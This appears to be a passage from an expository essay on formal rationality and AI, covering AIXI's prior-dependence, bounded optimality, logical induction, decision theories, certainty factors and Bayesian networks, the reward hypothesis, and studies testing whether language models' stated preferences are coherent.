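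A defender of AIXI can say that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural and suggest that their results could guide the search for a natural reference machine. Requiring the machine to be easy to describe on an ordinary one would not reliably exclude rigged machines, because a rigged machine's description is only slightly longer than that of the policy it favours, and a policy such as "always pull left" is very short. The requirement also leaves open which machine counts as ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking machines according to how briefly they can simulate one another, but he found that the calculation has no stable solution.

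### Standards that depend on the prior or exclude nothing

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it in Wald's sense. The farmer's barley failed that standard because mixing rice and millet did better in both kinds of year. But Leike and Hutter prove that if we allow every computable environment, all policies are Pareto optimal, even bad ones.

A rival can do better than a policy only if the two act differently at some point. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate the policy. Likewise, barley would be undominated if the farmer had to allow for years in which only barley grows. Dominance arguments therefore depend on a restricted list of possibilities, which a fully general agent does not have.

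The intelligence score ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the reference machine. Suppose AIXI, using one machine, begins by pulling left. We can design another universal machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where pulling left first means no reward ever, and any other first action means a reward of 1 forever. On that machine the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by pulling right scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that, with a suitable machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is a universal prior under which every policy is optimal. In that prior, random bits scramble the agent's actions before they take effect, so no action is better than another.

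### The remaining guarantees

A standard that doesn't depend on the prior would be more convincing. Theorists have mostly looked for a long-run standard, asking whether the agent's expected reward approaches the best possible in its actual environment.

| Standard | Requirement | Which policies meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | All |
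| Highest Legg–Hutter score | Highest expected reward, averaged by the prior | AIXI, on its own reference machine |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best possible reward shrinks to zero in every computable environment | No deterministic policy |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of that gap over time shrinks to zero in every computable environment | Some agents that explore more, but not AIXI |

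Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved the impossibility result in the third row. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites a stronger form of it, that for any given number smaller than 1/4, no deterministic policy can guarantee that the gap eventually stays below that number.

We can prove a better result if we restrict the environments. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If the process is also ergodic, the agent can always get back to any state it has left, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead eventually acts optimally in every environment of this kind. The disaster prior does no harm here, because a punishment that lasts forever is impossible in an ergodic environment.

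Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its credences recommend. Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this and meets the weak standard with any reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were the real one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an agent that predicts the total reward that would follow each possible action, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but sometimes acts at random, and it meets a more lenient version of the strong standard.

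Leike and Hutter doubt that such standards describe good agents. BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the weak standard by falling into a trap, since doing nothing is optimal once it can no longer earn reward. In the lever example, trying the right lever would be worthwhile if it were safe and ruinous if the threat were real, and until the agent tries it, it can rely only on its prior. Leike and Hutter leave open the question of what makes a general agent optimal, although they allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard relative to a chosen machine.

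### The best program for a given machine

AIXI's other difficulty is that nobody can run it. Even choosing the best move in chess by exhaustive calculation takes far too long. Because of this kind of limit, Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, look for the best program instead of the best action. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would have a higher expected utility in the environments it will face. Some program always meets this definition. For example, only finitely many programs fit in 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

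The best program can be worked out completely in simpler cases. Suppose a machine has three decision rules, with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. If the agent must act after exactly 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second rule. If it must act after 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second rule. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the agent gets nothing if no rule has finished. The 5-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while that of the 7-second rule is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the 5-second rule gives 0.375 and the 7-second rule gives 0.455, so the best program depends on the machine as well as the deadline.

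The best design need not be unique either. On the slower machine, running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule is also worth 0.25. In a simulated mail sorter, with letters arriving at random intervals at around six a minute, the best sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule, without extra computing power.

Russell and Subramanian recover some generality by tolerating a constant factor in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. A designer can build a program that runs the best rule for a deadline of 1 second, then the best rule for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this program does at least as well with the three rules as the best program for the random deadline does on the original machine. The designer then doesn't need to know the deadline in advance but still has to find good rules, and finding a bounded-optimal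 program is very hard in general.

### Credences about unproved theorems

A designer might also want a limited reasoner to have sensible credences about mathematics. But as an earlier example showed, a mathematician can fail the Dutch book test by being unsure of an unproved formula, even if the uncertainty is reasonable.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the test so that a computer can pass it. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each sentence of a formal language, and traders can buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true. Meanwhile a slow process proves theorems. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, so we consider every possibility that the theorems proved so far don't rule out by the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the reasoner if its losses stay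 within some fixed limit across all these possibilities, while its possible gains have no limit.

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some power of n. Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on it gains $0.50 every day, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

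Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that passes. To make this possible, they require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below $0.50. A trader that bought at every price below $0.50 and sold at every other price would profit at any price the reasoner posted. If the trader's orders must change smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither, and the algorithm can post that price.

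Many algorithms meet the criterion, because it rules out only unlimited gains by traders. An algorithm still passes if its prices for the first million days are changed arbitrarily, since traders can make only a limited profit from those days. Two such algorithms can therefore disagree completely about a conjecture today. They can also disagree forever about a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Each algorithm's price for that sentence must settle strictly between 0 and 1, but the criterion does not determine where.

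They nevertheless have a lot in common in the long run:

- **Convergence.** Every price settles down. If one kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could make at least $0.20 each time by buying low and selling high.
- **Coherence.** The final prices obey the rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.
- **Early recognition of patterns.** Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run. The reasoner eventually becomes confident that the next output will be one of these, long before anyone could finish running the program. If digits of π are hard to predict, its credence that a remote digit is 7 approaches 10%.

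*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, explains that a trader could profit from any efficiently recognisable pattern that the prices did not reflect. The weakness of these results is that convergence can be extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical and does not make decisions.

### Testing promises

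Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces one decision after another. It sees only the reward of the option it takes, and it tries to maximise the present reward without regard to later ones. Before each choice it estimates the reward it will get. It also considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

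- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation, and in these tests the rewards fall short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

An agent that always pulls the left lever fails this test. It receives 0.3 each time, while the hypothesis "pull right, and you will get 0.8" keeps predicting more, so the agent has to try the right lever. That lever gives 0.9, and the agent then has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. But the criterion would require the same experiment if the right lever really did end all rewards, so it suits settings where mistakes are not permanent.

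Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet the criterion for all hypotheses that run within the agent's own time limit, which resembles Putnam's argument about computable predictors.

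Their agents learn to use averages when they can't calculate exact values. Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of π, 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. Expected utility theory assumes that the agent can work out the digit. An agent that meets the criterion but can't predict such digits learns to value the first option at 0.5 and choose the second. As with logical induction, the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular decision.

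### Agents inside their own environment

AIXI's prior covers environments that programs can simulate, but AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI may fall outside that prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* calls this the grain of truth problem and acknowledges that its own agent has it too. Real agents are part of the world they model, and that world may also contain predictions or copies of them.

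Oesterheld and colleagues show with an example that this can make perfect rationality contradictory. One option pays 0.5. Another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would take that instead. If it knew it would take the second, that option would be worth 0, so it would take the first. No agent that chooses without randomising can both know what it will do and always take the better option. Their learning agent avoids the contradiction. Following the hypothesis "take the first option and get 0.5" always yields 0.5, so the agent must eventually average at least that much, which it can do only by taking the first option almost every time.

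Learning theorists often use another standard, regret, which is the difference between an agent's rewards and what some other choice would have given it. This agent does badly by that standard because whenever it takes 0.5, the other option would have given it 1, so its regret keeps growing. Randomising can reduce regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues object that it may also reduce the agent's actual rewards.

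The criterion does not determine how such agents treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle into any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself. These patterns include constant cooperation and mixtures of play that are almost entirely defection.

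### Three standards for decision theories

Philosophers face the same choice of standard in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Causal decision theory compares the options while holding fixed everything the choice can't affect, including the contents of the closed box. It therefore recommends taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

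Evidential decision theory ranks choices by the outcome the agent should expect, given that it makes each choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box brings an average of $990,000 and taking both brings $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treats the decision as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, for instance in the predictor's model of the agent. It selects the output that would have the best results if the procedure produced it everywhere it runs, and it also recommends taking one box.

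Evidential and functional decision theory disagree about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 on arrival. Once she is in town, paying can't affect the ride and gives her no useful evidence, so according to both causal and evidential decision theory she should not pay. If she follows either theory, the driver foresees that she won't pay and leaves her in the desert. According to functional decision theory she should pay, because the driver's prediction depends on the same procedure as her decision.

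| Theory | What it compares | Newcomb's problem | In town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects of the act, with everything else held fixed | Take both boxes | Don't pay |
| Evidential | Expected results, given the act and everything already known | Take one box | Don't pay |
| Functional | Results of the decision procedure wherever it runs | Take one box | Pay |

Each theory is, almost by definition, optimal by its own comparison. A causal decision theorist can accept that people who take one box end up richer but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents learn to take one box, but these agents learn only from the rewards that follow their choices, so they compare choices in nearly the evidential way. A designer who chooses a whole program before the driver examines it has a reason to build an agent that pays, although a traveller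 who has already arrived would keep $100 by refusing. No theorem about maximising expected utility determines which of these comparisons to use.

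## Have these theorems decided how AI systems were built?

Most of the agents in the previous section exist only on paper. Jaynes also imagined a robot that reasons about propositions, but he hoped it would help people write real programs. He found debates about how human brains reason too emotional to be useful, so he asked what rules we would want to build into a machine. In one of his examples, a policeman hears a burglar alarm, sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery, and immediately concludes that the man is dishonest. This does not follow logically, since the man might own the shop and be on his way home from a masquerade party without his key. Jaynes wanted rules that determine how strongly such evidence supports a conclusion.

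He chose requirements that a rational person would want to meet and derived the robot's rules from them, as Cox had done. Readers were free to design a different robot if this one did not reason as they did. He expected the robot to be most useful for problems that common sense cannot handle, such as comparing 100 possible causes using 10,000 observations. Like Cox, he restricted it to propositions that are definitely true or false.

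### Certainty factors

AI researchers faced Jaynes's question in practice when they built expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. One of these, MYCIN, was for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. In the mid-1970s, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised a way to combine its uncertain rules. David Heckerman explains in a review, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, why they did not use the probabilistic method that was common in medical programs. That method assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases, and that the symptoms were independent of one another given the disease. These assumptions made the programs practical to build but were often false.

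Shortliffe and Buchanan instead gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. Heckerman's example is a Mr Holmes, whose neighbour Dr Watson telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of only 0.5. A call from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons supports it with a factor of 0.9. Two positive factors x and y combine to x + y − xy, so the two calls together give

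0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

The rule that a ringing alarm indicates a burglary has a factor of 0.99. The system multiplies factors along a chain, which gives burglary a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94. The calculation is easy, and an engineer can add a new rule without changing the old ones. Certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in such systems.

### Cox's theorem as a weapon

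Supporters of probability were a minority. Simon Parsons says they held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985 because they felt other AI researchers were not giving them a fair hearing. Most researchers thought probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic problems.

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that the many new schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary. Cheeseman used Cox's theorem against fuzzy set theory, which allows an object to belong partly to a set. Since fuzzy set theory rejects the addition rule of probability, he reasoned that it must violate at least one of Cox's requirements.

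Cheeseman also answered an argument from MYCIN's designers. A medical expert had agreed that three observations gave a probability of 0.7 that a bacterium was *Streptococcus*, but would not accept that they gave a probability of 0.3 that it was something else. The expert felt that the observations were evidence for *Streptococcus*, not against it. Cheeseman replied that the argument left out the prior probability. If the probability of *Streptococcus* was 0.01 beforehand, the observations raised it to 0.7 and lowered the probability of the alternatives from 0.99 to 0.3. The observations therefore count as evidence for *Streptococcus* under probability theory too, as the expert felt they should.

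Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz used the theorem more systematically in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (1986). They divided Cox's assumptions into seven properties and asked which one each rival formalism fails to satisfy.

| Formalism | Main departure from Cox's assumptions |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy logic for vague events | Propositions need not be precisely defined |
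| Fuzzy logic that combines beliefs by the minimum | Belief in "A and B" depends only on the separate beliefs in A and in B |
| Shafer's belief functions | Some well-defined propositions need not have a degree of belief |
| Original certainty factors | The definition and the combination rule contradict each other |
| Repaired certainty factors | None, but they add assumptions of independence |

The contradiction in the fourth row is that the order of the evidence matters under the original definition but not under the original combination rule. By the definition, a factor of 0.5 closes half the gap between the current probability and 1, and a factor of −0.5 halves the current probability. Starting from 0.5, applying the positive factor first gives 0.75 and then 0.375, while applying the negative factor first gives 0.25 and then 0.625. The combination rule adds factors of opposite sign, so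 the total is zero in either order.

### The hidden assumptions of certainty factors

Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, removed the contradiction by redefining the factors in terms of odds. In one version of his definition, a factor of 0.5 means the evidence doubles the odds of the conclusion, and a factor of 0.9 means it multiplies them by 10. Two calls, one with each factor, together multiply the odds that the alarm is ringing by 20. This corresponds to a factor of 0.95, which is also the value the combination rule gives.

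Multiplying in this way is correct only if the two calls are independent both when the alarm is ringing and when it is not. Heckerman showed that the rules must also form a tree, so that no two chains of reasoning start from the same evidence, and he stressed that these conditions rarely hold in practice. The paper *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) had already derived much of the model from probability theory and an assumption of independence.

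These assumptions are stronger than those of the method that certainty factors were meant to improve on. Suppose we want to identify an aircraft from its speed and fuselage size, and the two clues are independent within each type of aircraft. They will usually not be independent among all the aircraft that are not airliners of a given type, because in that mixed group a very high speed suggests a fighter, and therefore a small fuselage.

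Mr Holmes's alarm shows what can go wrong. He remembers that an earthquake can set it off, and then hears on the radio that there has been one. The news should make him less worried about burglars, because an earthquake would explain the alarm. But suppose we add two rules: the broadcast indicates an earthquake (0.9998), and an earthquake indicates a ringing alarm (0.95). The factor for the alarm then rises from 0.95 to 0.997, and the factor for burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99.

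An engineer could add a rule that an earthquake is evidence against burglary. But that rule would lower Holmes's belief in a burglary even if nobody had telephoned, and in that case the earthquake should make no difference. Heckerman sees no accurate way to solve this with certainty factors except to write a separate rule for every combination of observations.

### The replies of Zadeh and Shafer

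Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy sets, had deliberately given up precise propositions. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (1985), he objected that probability theory is not expressive enough. He asked how it would represent "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are vague, and how anyone could infer from that statement the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

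One reply, from Van Horn, is to replace a vague statement such as "Jim is tall" with "Mary said that Jim is tall", which is definitely true or false and is evidence about Jim's height. This works for a program that has to estimate a height from vague language. It is less helpful for a program that must also answer in vague language, as Zadeh wanted. Horvitz and colleagues doubted that vague answers are desirable when the stakes are high, and imagined a doctor telling a patient that cancer is "somewhat likely". In *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (2002), Zadeh called probability theory and fuzzy logic complementary, and proposed that probability theory should be based on fuzzy logic.

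Shafer bases his case on situations where information is missing. Horvitz and colleagues discuss one of his examples, in which Fred reports that the streets are slippery. Fred speaks truthfully 80% of the time and says whatever comes into his head the other 20%. Shafer's theory gives "slippery" a belief of 0.8 because there is an 80% chance that Fred is speaking truthfully, which would guarantee that the streets are slippery. It gives "not slippery" a belief of 0.

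To calculate the probability that the streets are slippery, we also need a prior for slippery streets and the chance that Fred is right when he is careless. If that chance is 1/2, a prior of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.9, and a prior of 0.1 gives 0.5. Shafer's theory lets a person who can't estimate these numbers leave them out. Horvitz and colleagues reply that most decision analysts would insist that people can always estimate them when a decision depends on it. The example is also awkward for Shafer because anyone who knows that slippery streets are rare should be less confident than 0.8.

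Cox's theorem could not end this dispute, because Zadeh and Shafer rejected assumptions it needs, but it did show the two sides which assumptions to argue about. The statistician Dennis Lindley drew on scoring rules as well as axioms in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He also claimed, as a practical challenge, that probability could do anything the alternatives could, and do it better.

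### Bayesian networks

Meeting that challenge required answering the complaint about computation and data. Holmes's problem involves six true-or-false propositions: burglary, earthquake, alarm, the two calls and the radio broadcast. These have 64 possible combinations, so a full table of probabilities needs 63 separate numbers, and each further proposition doubles the table.

A Bayesian network, or belief network, needs far fewer numbers. We draw an arrow to each proposition from those that directly influence it, and record the proposition's probability for each combination of their truth values. Burglary and earthquake need one number each. The alarm depends on both, so it needs four. Each call depends only on the alarm, and the broadcast depends only on the earthquake, so they need two each. These 12 numbers are enough because the probability of any assignment of true or false to all the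 propositions is the product of the matching probabilities.

The network also handles the earthquake correctly, without a special rule for each case. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and that the alarm rings whenever either happens and at no other time. If Holmes learns only that the alarm is ringing, the probability of a burglary is about 1/2. If he then learns of an earthquake, it falls to 1/1,000. If he learns of the earthquake but has no news of the alarm, the probability of a burglary stays at 1/1,000.

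Networks suited the experts too. A certainty factor runs from symptom to disease, but Heckerman reports that doctors prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom. Those estimates are more stable, because the probability of a disease given a symptom changes whenever the disease becomes more or less common. Shortliffe, one of the two people who had devised certainty factors, concluded with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that networks overcome many of the earlier method's limitations.

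This history suggests that the theorem alone would not have been enough to make AI builders adopt probability. Cox published it in 1946, yet certainty factors still became standard almost thirty years later. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the theorem was still obscure in 1986. It does not reduce the number of probabilities a program needs, which was the main complaint about probability, and one can see the problem with the earthquake without knowing any theorem. Yet Heckerman promoted Cox's result and also helped make the case for networks. The theorem may have mattered most by persuading people like him to make probability practical instead of inventing another alternative to it.

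### Goals as sums of rewards

In reinforcement learning, researchers adopted a formalism before working out its axioms. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the hypothesis with starting a research programme that produced many of the field's best-known results and applications. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that the hypothesis's truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

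*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of lotteries over them. If the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the history's utility. This makes the reward hypothesis trivially true, because the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. The practical question is when a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, called a Markov reward, is enough.

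The answer is a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be a first step, and let A and B be two possible continuations. Each step has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and in terms of utilities the axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

For example, suppose a robot values reaching its charger at 3 and staying stuck at 0, and γ is 0.9 for an hour's wait. After the wait, the difference between the two must be 2.7. A shared first step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations or leave it alone, but can never reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward r represents them, with

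u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The reward is unique up to a positive multiplier, but this result requires preferences among all lotteries over histories. Inverse reinforcement learning identifies the reward less precisely, because behaviour leaves a potential function undetermined.

A wish for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose someone wants pasta the day after pizza and pizza the day after pasta. Their ranking of today's options depends on yesterday's dinner, so no reward that depends only on today's dinner can represent the goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that some tasks have no Markov reward in some environments, and gave an efficient method for identifying these cases. A designer can often solve the problem by including more in each observation. If today's observation includes yesterday's dinner, a Markov reward can be higher when the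 two dinners differ.

Goals with a limit on some average are harder to repair, because they violate the older axioms. For example, a self-driving taxi might have to be as fast as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. If a slow route uses 10 units and a fast one uses 14, the taxi must prefer the slow route. But if a coin toss decides between this trip and an easy one that uses 4 units, taking the fast route gives an average of 9, which is within the limit, so the taxi should prefer the fast route. This change of preference violates the independence axiom.

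A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that the limit only roughly expressed a trade-off, and that the designer should instead include a penalty for energy use in the reward. This defence assumes that we can always compare the parts of a goal and measure them on one scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reward function can express only goals of this kind. Bowling and colleagues themselves mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable.

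### Language models

Uniqueness theorems seem to have had even less influence on the design of today's language models. No theorem about belief or preference singles out the transformer, the type of neural network most of them use, or determines how large a model should be or what text it should learn from. Developers decide these things mainly by experiment.

The loss function used in pretraining is the closest thing to an exception. It depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If there are at least three possible tokens, the logarithm is the only smooth, strictly proper penalty of this kind, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. This is because, at an honest forecast, moving a little probability from one token to another must not change the expected penalty to first order. The slope of the penalty at p, multiplied by p, must therefore be the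 same for every token, and only the logarithm has a slope proportional to 1/p.

However, developers did not need this result to choose the logarithm. Minimising the logarithmic loss means making the training text as probable as possible under the model, and statisticians were fitting models to data this way long before language models existed.

The axioms behind the reward hypothesis bear more directly on the later training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. The fifth axiom matters little here, because the reward can be based on the whole conversation. The other four still apply. If one answer is kinder and another is more candid, the people judging them may have a preferential gap, but a reward function has to give each answer a number, which ranks them anyway.

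## Do trained AI systems obey the axioms?

Developers don't train language models to satisfy Savage's axioms or Cox's, but training might produce systems that satisfy them anyway. Researchers test this by asking a model many related questions and checking whether a single utility function, or a single set of credences, could account for all its answers.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence for coherent preferences. The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any tendency to favour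 one letter.

Since the answers vary from one attempt to the next, they gave each outcome a range of utilities, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if x has a mean 1 unit higher than y and both variances are 1/2, the model should pick x 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curves to some of the comparisons and used them to predict others. The larger the model, the more accurate the predictions were.

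"Utility Engineering" also tested the axioms separately. The transitivity test sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles in the model's preferences. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The expected utility test offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The same trend appeared when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for instance when the lottery was a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 and the prizes were victories by particular candidates.

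Their test of completeness is less convincing. They measured how firmly a model favoured one outcome over the other, and larger models were more decisive. But a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. If it picks each of two jobs half the time, adding Thornley's $1,000 bonus to one would help show whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

In at least one respect, larger models were less like the textbook agent. When Mazeika and colleagues offered a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the larger models' answers fitted hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. Under exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, each further month reduces it by a smaller proportion. Suppose an agent values a reward t years away at 1/(1 + t) of its face value. It then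 prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, but prefers $150 in eleven years to $100 in ten. If it still discounts this way ten years later, it will switch to preferring the $100, and a trader could charge it for the switch.

### Changes of wording and format

Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives. They report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges this result. When GPT-4o rated pairs of countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it consistently valued lives equally. On a four-point scale without one, it showed unequal preferences.

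*Utility Engineering* contains a partial reply. A model may deny a preference when asked directly but show it across thousands of choices, and chatbot training encourages neutral answers. Mazeika and colleagues also repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. But every variation still forced a choice, so the results don't show what would happen if the model could decline.

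A large exchange rate can also make a weak preference look strong. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N people is a·ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries and b is 0.46 higher for one of them. Saving one person in that country then has the same utility as saving ten in the other, since 0.2 × ln(10) is 0.46. But if the difference between two utilities has a variance of 1, the model would pick the favoured country only 68% of the time when the same number of people would be saved in either. The exchange rate is large because saving more people changes the model's choices so little.

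A simpler inconsistency is that some models' choices depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. This supports their interpretation, but an agent acting on a single answer would still behave differently depending on the order.

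Newer models also fail stricter tests. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model was given a description of a customer and asked what that customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that the customer would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $450 for flight Y, which costs $380. X is then $100 below the customer's limit and Y is $70 below it, so the price of Y would have to fall by $30 to make the two offers equally good. Ford and colleagues also asked the models for this price change directly and compared their answers with the change calculated this way.

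They asked each of 300 questions 15 times so that random variation would largely average out. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance could explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 13%. Even the best single assignment of dollar values left an average error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest detectable disagreements but the largest error for hotels. Its answers may have varied too much for the tests to detect disagreements.

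These questions concern a customer's preferences, not the model's. They also require exact amounts of money, so a model could rank all the offers consistently and still fail. Ford and colleagues note that people also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and their study has no human data for comparison. But a program that used a model's answers to shop for someone could buy a different flight depending on which question it asked.

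Context also affects models' choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, but a treat may give the buyer a real reason to spend more. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate of premium choices by 36%. This effect, which people also show, is harder to reconcile with a fixed utility for goods and money.

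### Preferences and effort

If a model's fitted utilities worked like human desires, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced-choice method for outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices held back for testing.

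They then gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each pair of texts came from two prompts, one offering an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other offering one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models, which did not see the offers, judged which text was better. To check that the judges could detect differences in quality, Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt.

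| First prompt, compared with second | How often the first text won, without ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, compared with low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
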